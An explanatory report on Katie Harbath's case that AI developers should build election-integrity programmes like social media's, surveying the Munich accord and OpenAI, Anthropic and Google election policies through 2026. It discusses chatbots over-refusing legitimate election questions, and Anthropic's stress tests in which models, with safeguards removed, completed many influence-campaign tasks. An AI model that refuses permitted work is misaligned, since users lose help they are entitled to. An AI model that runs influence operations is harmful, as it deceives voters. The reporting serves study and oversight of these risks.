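# Katie Harbath on what AI companies should learn from social media about elections

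## Who is Katie Harbath, and what did social media platforms build for elections after 2016?

Katie Harbath is an American consultant and writer on technology and democracy who coordinated Facebook's work on elections around the world from 2013 to late 2019. She now argues that developers of artificial intelligence such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need election policies, teams that enforce them, and public accounts of the results, all of which social media platforms built after 2016.

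The platforms built what people in the field call election-integrity programmes, which are the rules, staff, tools and outside contacts a company uses to keep its products from harming an election. Facebook (whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021) and its rivals built most of theirs between 2017 and 2020, and had cut back much of them by early 2024. Anyone who wants AI companies to follow this example has to account for those cuts too.

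### Campaigns, Facebook and consulting

Harbath said at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that she started at the Republican National Committee in 2004 as a digital campaigner. Facebook hired her after the 2010 elections to work with Republican politicians, according to *Hit Refresh* (2022), a profile in her old university's Letters & Science magazine. She rose to oversee as many as 60 people, who trained political parties to use the platform and helped design its election policy. That figure comes from an early 2022 Wall Street Journal profile, which Fox Business reprinted as *Facebook’s former elections boss now questions social media’s impact on politics*.

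Facebook took Harbath off elections work in late 2019 and later turned down her proposal to prepare for 2024, when an unusually large number of countries would vote. On 6 January 2021 she watched on television as supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. She told the Journal that the day was key to her decision to leave, and she resigned that March.

She then founded Anchor Change, a consultancy and newsletter. She also joined the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that former Facebook employees set up to share what they knew about limiting the harm platforms do. The institute called her its elections programme lead in a notice about her op-ed on election readiness. By early 2024 she was chief global affairs officer at Duco Experts, a technology consulting firm. She said on the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Ballot Box Briefing* that the job let her see how companies across the industry,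 including AI platforms, were handling elections. Her memoir, *Disrupting Politics*, came out in October 2026.

Harbath has a financial interest in her advice, because when she tells a company that it needs election expertise, she is recommending something she sells. *Work With Me* lists a briefing service for leadership teams at $7,500 a month and an embedded advisory role at $12,000 a month. The page also quotes praise from an unnamed executive at one of the "Magnificent 7", the seven large American technology companies that include Meta and Google's parent. In Anchor Change's *Ethics and Transparency Disclosure* (2026), she states that she consults mainly for technology companies and non-profits, and that non-disclosure agreements prevent her from naming every client. Outsiders therefore can't check which of the firms she writes about are also her clients. Her financial interest doesn't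 make the advice wrong, and the work gives her a view of these companies that most critics lack.

### What went wrong in 2016

For about twenty years the companies had treated elections as an opportunity. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Brief History of Tech and Elections*, which Harbath co-wrote in 2022 from the companies' own announcements, describes platforms that co-hosted candidate debates, registered voters and boasted of how much their users talked about politics. In 2012 Facebook publicised a study in *Nature* which found that its "I Voted" button raised turnout. Harbath shared the companies' enthusiasm, and told her university's magazine, "We wanted 2016 to be known as the Facebook election." According to Anchor Change's *Frequently Asked Questions*, she coded Facebook's Election Day reminders for every country by herself for two years, before a product team existed.

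Harbath dates the start of the slide to 9 May 2016. The Philippines voted that day, and the Center says the winner regularly used online harassment to silence critics. On the same day, a former contractor accused Facebook of keeping conservative stories out of its list of trending topics. The Brexit referendum and Trump's victory followed, and three separate problems became apparent.

One problem was covert foreign influence. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as ordinary users, exposed 126 million Americans to its content before and after the election, Harbath wrote in *I Worked at Facebook. It's Not Ready for This Year's Election Wave* (The New York Times, 2022). That figure measures reach, not how many people changed their minds. False stories were another problem, and many of the people who wrote them, such as teenagers in Macedonia, did it for money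 rather than politics. A third was advertising. The Trump campaign credited Facebook with its win, but outsiders could not find out which ads it had run, what they contained or whom they targeted. Facebook did not disclose until September 2017, ten months after the vote, that it had found election ads originating in Russia.

As the news changed, Harbath's job shifted from promoting Facebook to keeping troll farms, criminals and foreign governments from abusing it. By 2022, she put social media's balance of good to harm in politics at "52-48—and trending south".

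Harbath and some of her former colleagues disagree about why Facebook struggled. She told the university magazine that the conversations she took part in weighed free expression against preventing harm, which she finds a harder choice than the one implied by the familiar charge that Facebook put profit before safety. In internal documents cited in the Journal's profile, integrity staff, whose job was to assess harm to users, complained that the policy team, to which Harbath belonged, often ranked business and political concerns above the risks. Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute, called her "the face of the people who told us 'no'", though he also called her the honourable opposition.

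### The parts of the programme

Moderators can't enforce rules that nobody has defined, though platforms didn't always write the rules first. A company's trust and safety team writes its rules on use and content and acts on violations. An AI developer's equivalent document is its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. The Integrity Institute's *Elections integrity best practices* (2023), a guide for companies starting out, notes that most platforms ban false claims about the mechanics of voting, such as where and when to vote, but differ on other political falsehoods and on what to do when a prominent politician lies. Facebook, for example, exempted politicians' posts from fact-checking.

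After their executives testified to Congress in 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter announced public libraries of political ads and identity checks meant to stop foreign buyers. Two years later, Twitter banned political ads, Google reduced the options for targeting them, and Facebook kept them with more disclosure and more user control. According to the Institute's guide, a ban also blocks get-out-the-vote drives and stops outside groups from buying ads to correct a late rumour.

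This work required staff whose core roles, according to the guide, include content policy, operations, legal, partnerships, communications, product and threat intelligence, which means finding and investigating organised abuse such as covert foreign influence campaigns. Facebook published its first reports on such networks in the 2017–18 cycle and opened a "war room" in 2018, where staff dealt with problems as they arose. Harbath credits the new policies and specialists with the removal of 52 influence networks in 2021. Her biography at the Center for Journalism Ethics mentions a 30-person global elections team, while in her op-ed she cites more than 500 full-time employees in 2019 and 30,000 people working on safety and security overall. Even so, she wrote, the company could cover national elections in only three major countries at once.

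An escalation path sets out in advance who decides urgent or disputed cases. The Institute says a platform should be able to rule on a new post from a presidential candidate within an hour, and should record who decided and why. Such a path can become overloaded, as Facebook's experience shows. "Escalations" there meant potential public-relations crises and high-profile complaints, and Harbath told the Journal that they took up 80 percent of her time. She complained that daily crises crowded out planning.

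Social media companies prepared break-the-glass measures, which are temporary restrictions to use only in case of a crisis, such as slowing the spread of all viral posts. These measures are awkward to switch off because someone has to decide when the election is over. Facebook and Google faced a version of this problem when they suspended political ads after the 2020 vote. Georgia still had two Senate runoffs to hold, so the companies had to make an exception for them.

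The remaining parts connect the platform to the people who run elections. In June 2020 Facebook announced a Voter Information Center. Facebook also attached labels with vetted information to posts that mentioned voting. This information is only as reliable as its sources, so companies also need standing contacts with election officials and civic groups. The guide advises starting at least a year ahead. In the United States the rules can differ between counties, and in some other countries the election authority is partisan.

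### One false post, start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how the parts work together. On the Monday before a Tuesday election, a post tells one party's supporters in a single county that their voting day has moved to Wednesday because of long queues.

Software that scans for voting terms flags the post with the false voting date, and the county clerk sends the link to a company reporting address the clerk has had for a year. The operations team puts the post at the top of the queue because the polls open in hours. A moderator finds the rule against false voting dates, confirms the real date with the clerk's office and removes the post. If a candidate had written it, the moderator would have escalated it to a named executive. Colleagues search for screenshots and copies. Threat-intelligence staff look at the account, find that it is one of forty that one operator created the same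 week, take them all down and alert other platforms. Meanwhile, users in the county who look up the election see a link to the clerk's page. The company logs each decision and, after the election, publishes the case in its report on influence operations.

In practice, the guide warns, posts often get most of their views before a human reviewer has finished. Counting removals measures how much moderators did, not whether false posts kept anyone from voting. *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024) describes the best outside evidence, a 2022 test in which the advocacy group Global Witness and a New York University team submitted ads with false voting information, including wrong dates and places, to three platforms. YouTube rejected every ad. Facebook approved 7 of 20. TikTok, which officially takes no political ads, approved 18 of 20, and later called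 the study outdated and said it had since improved its detection. Platforms review ads before anyone sees them, so these should have been easier to catch than ordinary posts.

### The retreat

Facebook had already disbanded its civic integrity team by the end of 2020. The broad retreat began two years later, and Barrett and colleagues think money was by far the biggest reason, as advertising revenue fell and the companies laid off staff. Meta cut some 21,000 jobs, and its elections team went from more than 300 people to 60 by the November 2022 midterms. The company says that many employees without "elections" in their titles still work on them. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, had dismissed about 80 percent of its employees by the following spring. He has said that its elections unit is gone.

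Platforms also loosened their rules. On 2 June 2023, YouTube announced that it would stop removing false claims about the 2020 presidential election (Wenn, 2023, *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation*). Wenn found that most other policies had not changed since the 2022 midterms and were enforced inconsistently. Meta decided to accept ads that called the 2020 result illegitimate, but still refused ads that made the same claim about a current or future election. Trump soon ran an ad about a "rigged" 2020 election.

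Election work had also become politically risky. Yoel Roth ran trust and safety at Twitter when it labelled Trump's false fraud claims and then blocked his account. After Roth resigned, Musk attacked him in public, and death threats drove his family from their home. Republicans in Congress held hearings on an alleged plot to censor conservatives and investigated outside researchers. Roth told Barrett and colleagues that companies had "no air cover" for keeping the work going, only pressure to cut it. In a report that KVIA carried, the media scholar David Karpf argued that Musk's example had made it easier for other companies to retreat.

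The cuts continued in 2024. Meta ran no war room that year, according to a New York Times report listed in Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, which had used more than 90 outside organisations. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) protested in a letter that voters were heading into the midterms without the programme.

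In a January 2022 op-ed, Harbath argued that no company can improvise an election plan in days or weeks, and that Facebook should consider hiring at least 1,000 more full-time employees before 2024, but Meta did the opposite. Soon afterwards, in Anchor Change's *What I'm Learning in Brazil*, she accepted the criticism that she had focused too much on Facebook, and worried that everyone was "fighting the last battle". When The New York Times reported in 2023 that the fight against disinformation was waning, she objected in *One Click Deeper* that this was too simple, because teams still existed, even at Twitter. Only the opening of that post is public.

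She took the same line in a February 2024 PBS interview, published as *Can social media companies safeguard the 2024 election against misinformation* (Yang and Zahn). Asked whether the platforms were more vulnerable than in 2020, she said "It's just different" and that nobody would know how ready they were until something happened. When the interviewer, John Yang, asked whether Meta's distinction between past and future elections was too fine, Harbath answered that all such policies involve trade-offs, that even defining "political" is hard, and that a blunt rule would take down more legitimate speech than many people want. She said self-regulation has to come first because the technology moves so fast, but that government has a role too, and that companies and government should be able to hold each other to account.

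By early 2026, Harbath no longer thought that restoring the old programme would be enough, even for the platforms that had invented it. She told subscribers in Anchor Change's *Coming this week* that "the playbook from 2020 won't work" and that trust and safety teams had to write policies and build escalation paths at once.

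## What does Harbath say AI companies should build, and does the comparison hold?

Harbath made her case to AI companies between 2023 and 2026 in newsletter posts, a podcast and one joint publication. She seldom spells out the comparison with social media, so readers have to piece the argument together from what she says about timing, staff and sources.

### The argument, in order of date

Harbath began with timing in *The Four Phases of Election Cycles* (2023). She wrote that platforms often bury changes to their election policies in Friday-afternoon announcements or in footnotes to broader updates, and that you need to know which phase of the election cycle you are in to read those signals. Only the opening of the post is public. It ends before she names the phases and doesn't mention AI.

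Harbath turned to AI in early 2024 on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Explainer Episode 63*, a Federalist Society podcast, shortly before technology companies signed the Munich accord, a voluntary pledge against deceptive AI in elections. She said many developers were banning political use of their tools until they could work out proper limits, and people were already getting round the bans. She expected companies to react to much of the abuse rather than catch it in advance, and she wanted them to be more open about how they made decisions and how much they would miss. By then she was also working on guardrails for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and she said of that work, "there's no playbook for it".

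Harbath comes closest to listing what she wants built in *How tech companies can help secure the election after Election Day*, which her firm, Anchor Change, published with the advocacy group Protect Democracy less than two weeks before the US vote of November 2024. The paper counts generative AI among the critical sources of election information, but mentions it only once and addresses its advice to "platforms" in general. Five of the six most dangerous periods it identifies fall after Election Day, between the count and the inauguration. It argues that companies can adapt what they already do in four areas: staffing and escalation, outside contacts, monitoring and enforcement, and authoritative information. Because the paper came out so close to the election, its advice could help only companies that already had the staff and the contacts.

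In early 2026 Harbath returned to the question of timing and made a series of forecasts about individual companies. OpenAI had mentioned in a newsletter that it would say more about its election plans, and Harbath told Anchor Change subscribers that platforms were making their 2026 decisions right then, "even if they won't announce them for months". She was right about the timing of OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported the company's plan on 27 May.

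Most of the series is for paying subscribers. Anchor Change's *Premium Content Library* gives only the title of the OpenAI post, "The First Tech Company To Tell Candidates How To Run on AI", and lists nothing on Google, which Harbath had also promised to cover. The title apparently refers to *Special Edition*, an essay by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jones (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* that Lehane urged candidates to propose policies such as free access to basic AI tools. This advice has little to do with election safeguards.

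In *Anthropic* (10 February 2026), a largely admiring profile, Harbath called the company a contrarian willing to risk government contracts for its principles. But she doubted the promise in its Super Bowl commercials that ads would come to AI but not to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. She wrote that she had seen too many companies make blanket promises like that and then walk them back. She was writing about advertising, but a company could also walk back a flat ban on political use. A note at the top discloses that Claude drafted the profile from her answers to its questions, and that she edited and fact-checked the result. Only part of the profile is public, and her account of what Anthropic did in the 2024 elections is behind the paywall.

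Harbath's fullest public discussion of the choices made inside an AI company is Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from May 2026. The company has to decide whether its chatbot will answer questions such as which candidate shares the user's values. Refusing too often is paternalistic, but answering everything may sway votes. When building the model, the company also decides what goes into the training data, what counts as neutral and when to search the web. Its contracts with publishers help determine which sources the chatbot can use. Harbath points out that several major news organisations block AI companies' scrapers, which leaves an opening for anyone who floods the web with text written for machines to retrieve.

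Put in order, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Voters get election information from AI tools, often without realising it.
2. Companies can't find every problem in advance, so they need people who can react fast, and they should be candid about what they miss.
3. Rules, staff and contacts take months to put in place.
4. Social media companies have already learned how to organise this kind of work.
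5. Therefore AI developers should build election-integrity programmes well ahead of each vote, and tell the public how they perform.

Harbath's comparison assumes that AI companies can learn from social media companies, but her statements on this can seem contradictory. She said in early 2024 that there was no playbook, in October 2024 that companies needn't start from scratch, and in 2026 that the 2020 playbook wouldn't work. These statements are consistent if she means that AI companies need the same functions as social media companies but different rules. An AI developer still needs someone to call at midnight, for example, but rules for users' posts are little help in deciding which publishers a chatbot should quote.

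### The four tasks inside an AI developer

Staffing and escalation change least between social media and AI. If a chatbot starts giving the wrong closing time for polls in one state on the eve of an election, there is no post to remove, so somebody needs the authority to change the model's instructions, block the topic or switch off a feature, and engineers have to be on call to do it. OpenAI (2024) described such a group in slides for the California Senate, with members from its safety, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams. OpenAI has also hired as if the comparison held, recruiting people who did election work at Meta. Aspen Digital's *Becky Waite* says the head of OpenAI's global elections team directed Meta's work on the 2022 US elections, and Stanford Law School's *Josh Lawson* describes a leader of OpenAI's product policy work who used to be Meta's head of electoral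 risk.

Outside contacts are harder for AI companies to use than for social media companies. A county clerk who finds a false post can send the company a link, but a clerk who hears that a chatbot misinformed a voter has a screenshot at best. The company may get a different answer when it types in the same question. A useful reporting channel would have to collect the exact wording of the question, the time and the version of the product.

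For monitoring and enforcement, the joint piece recommends break-the-glass measures and written criteria for borderline cases. A chatbot has no public feed to watch, so the developer has to use software to screen conversations. Harper (2024), in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), describes input classifiers that check what the user typed and output classifiers that check the model's response before the user sees it. Anthropic says it combines automated classifiers with a threat intelligence team. As a break-the-glass measure, Harper suggests labels and pop-ups that a company can deploy when a new false story spreads during an election.

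AI companies can direct users to authoritative information through a redirect or a live data feed. Harbath approves of OpenAI and Anthropic working with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies voting information, and discloses that she sits on its board. She adds that such partnerships mostly cover procedure, and that candidate information is harder. Harper would rather send people to official state and local websites, because third-party sites can fall behind on changes in the law everywhere. Official sources at the federal level have since become less dependable. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported on a test in which chatbots cited dead links to Department of Justice and federal cybersecurity agency pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

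### What the CDT's list adds

Harper's report came out three months before the joint piece, is addressed only to AI developers and makes 22 recommendations. They include all four tasks, but Harper goes much further on rules. He wanted developers to ban campaign work and demographic targeting, at least in the short term. He also wanted them to keep generative tools out of political ads, withhold software that clones real voices, and not use a chatbot's memory of past conversations to tailor its political answers, since those answers might just reflect people's existing leanings.

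Harbath was more relaxed about campaigns using AI. In the 2024 podcast she treated blanket bans as a stopgap, and she liked the idea of poorly funded campaigns using AI to produce and translate material. Harper granted that challengers could benefit this way but thought nobody yet knew enough about the misuses.

One of Harbath's recommendations is that AI developers test how their models answer common election questions, in several languages, and publish the results. This has no real counterpart on social media. Facebook couldn't know in advance what its users would post, but an AI developer can put thousands of questions to its own model before voters do, which makes its job easier in this respect.

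The two also differ on public reporting of results, which is not among the joint piece's four tasks. On the podcast, Harbath asked companies to explain their decisions and the limits of their detection. Harper asks for reports at least quarterly in major election years, with the number of queries that broke the rules, the error rates of the classifiers and the make-up of the trust and safety teams. A frank blog post could satisfy Harbath's request, while Harper's reports would give outsiders numbers to compare from year to year.

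### Users' speech and the company's own

Platforms shape public information by ranking and removing what other people say, whereas a chatbot shapes it by writing its own text. Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026), in *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, call this a move from "curative" to "generative" governance. They audited ChatGPT's answers shortly before the 2024 US election and concluded that voluntary safeguards were failing and that new accountability frameworks were needed.

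Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, see the same difference but still think most of the lessons transfer. Both sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, so they have a stake in that model. They argue that chatbot users also need a way to object to false or harmful content, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They found the AI companies' rules "paper-thin". OpenAI's ran to just over 1,000 words, and Meta's AI policy to about three pages, compared with roughly 80 for its social media standards. They also note that a US law, Section 230, generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, while most legal experts expect chatbots to get no such protection. An AI developer may therefore have a stronger financial reason to prevent errors than Facebook had.

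The comparison with social media holds up much better when people misuse a model than when the model itself gives wrong answers. If someone uses a model to fake a candidate's voice or write posts for a troll farm, that user has broken the developer's rules, and the developer can use the methods social media companies used in 2020, such as investigating, banning the account and warning other companies. If the chatbot gives a voter the wrong date, nobody has broken a rule. The product is faulty, and the developer needs to test and fix it.

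Faults of this kind are also hard to see from outside because most conversations are private. Opponents, reporters and fact-checkers could all come across the same false post on Facebook, but a wrong answer in a chat reaches one person, who asked because they didn't know. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand how these systems affect politics. Monitors would also have no neutral default to compare answers against. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* notes that Anthropic aims for even-handedness between political sides while OpenAI aims mainly for objectivity, and that the two goals can call for different answers to the same question.

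AI companies and their backers are also spending money on the elections their products describe. By June 2026, super PACs focused on AI (committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates) had put $43.3 million into congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report. The largest network, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It follows a model the crypto industry used in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards. In one New York primary, the two sides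 spent more than $15 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety law.

Harbath told NPR that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mostly from executives' personal donations and corporate committees. She called the new spending "a real experiment" in whether such sums can sway races the way the companies want. The spending creates a conflict of interest that Facebook's programme was never designed to handle. A New Yorker could ask ChatGPT about Bores while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for ads against him. That gives voters a good reason not to take the company's neutrality on trust, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT treated Bores unfairly.

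### Three objections

Platforms with far more staff than OpenAI often failed to enforce their own rules. Fung made this point for CNN in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation* in January 2024, when OpenAI barred campaigns from using its tools, and expected OpenAI to do no better. Harbath herself wrote in June 2026, introducing Anchor Change's *Replay* of a webinar, that platforms' enforcement was lagging behind their policies. If the platforms' programme didn't work, AI companies have little reason to copy it. But Motyl and Gurley say in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that the thousands of experts employed in 2020 largely averted a repeat of earlier fiascos. This is a judgement from inside the profession, and no measurement supports it. YouTube's clean record in the 2022 test with false voting ads is better evidence that competent enforcement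 was possible.

The objection is stronger if it is about whether the work will last. Harris (2024), who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, told a Senate subcommittee that those teams no longer existed. Harbath's four tasks would not stop an AI company from disbanding its own teams after a bad year.

Motyl and Gurley also argue that distribution matters more than generation. They compare making a deepfake to carving a misleading map on the wall of a remote cave, which does little harm until someone spreads it. They would therefore put the pressure on social media companies, whose algorithms carry divisive content to millions. People can also run open models on their own computers with the safety features removed, where no developer's election team can intervene. The argument about distribution is largely right for fake images and audio, and OpenAI's *Election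 information and safeguards in 2026* acknowledges that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms.

It doesn't work for answers, because a chatbot that gives out a wrong deadline both produces and distributes the error. Only 9 percent of voters in Harbath's May 2026 poll said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote. But she cites another poll in which 62 percent planned to look up candidates on Google Search, where AI-written summaries now reach 2.5 billion users worldwide. Google is therefore a distributor as well as a developer, though neither of those figures measures how many voters read such a summary about an election.

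Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, dispute the premise that AI matters much to elections. They argue that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 didn't arrive, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the estimated average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI can itself lower trust in democracy. Harbath partly agrees. Her motto for 2024 was "panic responsibly", and she worried that talk of AI interference would erode confidence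 in elections even where there was little interference.

Newer experiments suggest that conversation may persuade voters where ads don't. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot set up to favour Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade, and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions, so the result shows what a company or campaign could do rather than what happens when a voter asks ChatGPT a question.

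Much of Harbath's case doesn't depend on persuasion, though. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer loses their vote without changing their mind about anything. Simon and Altay are also writing about national elections, while Harbath said in 2024 that she worried most about races further down the ballot, where there may be no local newsroom left to expose a fake recording and a few votes can decide the winner.

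## What have AI companies promised and built, from the Munich accord to the 2026 midterms?

AI developers and social media platforms signed the Munich accord, a joint promise about elections, at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) counted 20 signatories that day. The list later grew to 27, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Web searches turn up no comment by Harbath on the accord.

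The accord was voluntary, and its commitments ran only through the end of 2024. By the November 2026 midterms, each company was working under its own rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved away from their original flat bans on campaigning.

### What the accord covered

The companies signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). It defines deceptive election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake how a candidate, election official or other key figure looks, sounds or acts, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote.

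The accord's definition leaves out text, so it covers a cloned voice that announces the wrong polling day but not a chatbot that types the wrong day in answer to a question. The accord is also about deliberate deception, and a chatbot's ordinary factual errors aren't deliberate.

The Munich accord exempts models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Shortly before the signing, Harbath said on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Super Elections Year* podcast that vendors were springing up that would use AI to make fake news stories and videos for campaigns and others. She said people hadn't paid enough attention to how to regulate these vendors. If one of them built its service on a model meant mainly for business customers, the accord might not cover it.

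Signatories of the Munich accord made eight commitments. They promised to develop technology such as provenance marking (metadata or a hidden watermark that shows where a file came from), assess their models for election risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to what they found. They also promised to share tools and lessons with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and support public education.

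A company could keep most of these promises without achieving much, because they require effort rather than results. Signatories were "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" marking what their models produced. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) pointed out that the accord stopped short of a ban and mostly described work already under way. The accord also has no penalties, no deadlines for particular steps and no reporting format. Some important companies didn't sign it. Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, isn't on the Munich Security Conference's list of signatories.

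### Did the companies keep their word?

A year later the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to find out. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the eight commitments with companies' replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, their progress reports on the accord's website that September, and their answers to the Center's own request in December. Only 12 of the 27 companies answered the December request. The researchers accepted every claim as true without trying to verify it, and for each commitment they kept a company's best rating from the three sources.

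Judged by this method, Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments. The Brennan Center found that Anthropic met four of them: assessing its models, detecting deceptive content, responding to it and being open with the public. Anthropic partly met the commitments on technology, industry cooperation and outside experts, and did not meet the one on public education. It hadn't replied to the December request.

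These ratings measure how fully a company filled in its reports, and they are weak evidence of how well it protected elections. OpenAI got "not met" for assessing its models the first two times because its reports didn't mention the subject. It got "met" in December, a month after the US vote, when it described its testing by outside experts. But OpenAI had already said in January 2024 that it tested new systems this way before release, so only its reporting had changed.

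Anthropic lost points on technology partly because it named no tool for tracing where content came from. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, the policy analyst Bernard (2026) notes that Anthropic offers no models that generate images, video or audio, so it had little content to mark. The Center still held Anthropic to this commitment, although it excused the chip designer Arm from commitments that didn't fit Arm's business.

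The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) contains the companies' own summaries of their work. OpenAI wrote that it had added C2PA metadata to every image from DALL·E 3, its image model at the time, and had disrupted "several" covert influence operations. Google said it had extended its SynthID watermark to text, audio and video, and had restricted answers to election questions in many of its AI products. Anthropic said it had tested its models before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, Britain and the European Union, and had published its method. None of the three said how many accounts it had suspended for breaking election rules.

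The Center's main criticism is that the accord didn't require companies to report anything, set no common measures for reporting and gave outside groups no way to audit them. Many companies could therefore get good publicity from signing without accounting for what they did afterwards. The Center recommends that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

The conference held a roundtable on the accord in February 2025, but the eight commitments had already expired. By March 2026, Warner was writing to the companies again. When Bernard surveyed the field that June, whether a company had signed in 2024 was a poor predictor of whether it had a plan for the midterms. Microsoft had apparently published nothing new. Meta's election statement contained no information on safeguards for its own chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic had each issued a detailed statement,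 and Google had updated a general page on elections.

### Policy

In the 2024 podcast, Harbath discussed AI companies' election work in terms of policy, enforcement and transparency. Of the three, the companies' policies have changed most.

In January 2024 OpenAI barred people from using its tools to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, because it was still working out how persuasive those tools might be. It also barred chatbots that pose as real people. Within days, Dean.Bot had broken both rules. The chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, and a super PAC that supported Phillips was behind it. OpenAI removed the developer's account. The bot was easy to catch because it was public and had the candidate's name on it. A campaign that quietly used ChatGPT to draft leaflets would have been much harder to spot.

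OpenAI's policy for 2026 is narrower. It prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the company doesn't accept political ads this cycle. But campaigns may use its products for internal briefings, planning, translation, everyday writing and administration. Harbath had anticipated a change in *The AI & Election Tech Forecast Series* (2026), which picked out a passage in an OpenAI newsletter suggesting that the company's election policies might have to evolve along with its technology.

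The new position is not entirely clear. Bernard noticed in June that OpenAI's formal policy still banned "any use" for political campaigning, while its election statement allowed some uses. A campaign worker who read both would not know whether drafting a volunteer schedule was allowed. The statement also gives no threshold for "scaled", so a campaign can't tell how many versions of a fundraising email would be too many.

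In May 2024, three months after the accord, Anthropic also changed its usage policy to prohibit political campaigning and lobbying more clearly. By then, Taiwan, Bangladesh and Indonesia had voted and India was still voting. The delay illustrates Harbath's point about settling the rules well before an election, although Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, not a new ban.

Two years later, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists prohibitions on deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting. The list does not include ordinary campaigning, and Anthropic now counts "creating campaign content" in its tests as a legitimate request that its chatbot, Claude, should fulfil.

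Harbath was broadly right to treat the blanket bans as a stopgap. The narrower rules have some merit, because a ban that a company can't enforce mostly penalises the campaigns that obey it. However, they are harder to apply, because reviewers now have to decide whether something is deceptive or produced at too large a scale, rather than only whether it is campaign work.

Google's main safeguard for its chatbot in 2024 was to limit which election questions it would answer. By June 2026, Bernard found, the Gemini chatbot and the chatbot-style AI Mode in Google's search engine both responded to election questions, though ordinary search results still left out AI-written material. Google also runs a social media platform, YouTube, and its other rules mostly govern distribution, as a platform's rules do. Political advertisers must disclose AI in election ads, and YouTube creators must disclose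 realistic AI content. Candidates can also ask YouTube to remove AI imagery of themselves, according to Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Bernard could not find an account of what stops someone from making fakes with Google's own image and video generators.

### Enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they combine software that looks for violations with investigators who look for organised abuse. Only Anthropic's election statement gives pass rates for how well its models follow the rules.

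Its basic test used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate. A model had to refuse the harmful requests and carry out the others, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or with about one mistake.

The models did worse in longer conversations, in which Anthropic simulated people working step by step towards an influence operation, with fake personas and invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. The failures matter more here than they would in a test of single questions, because someone running a network of fake accounts can try again, at least until the company notices and bans them. Anthropic says extra monitoring in live use reduces the risk further, but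 it doesn't say by how much.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 and a more restricted model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic thinks they would still have needed substantial human direction. Protecting voters here therefore depends on the safeguards, because the models are increasingly capable of the work. This somewhat supports Motyl and Gurley's warning about open models.

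These numbers are useful, but Anthropic chose the prompts, ran the tests and reported the scores itself. It also published them in April, more than six months before the vote.

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and their running mates in the month before the 2024 election. The estimate doesn't include how many such images got through, so it isn't enough to calculate how well the filter worked.

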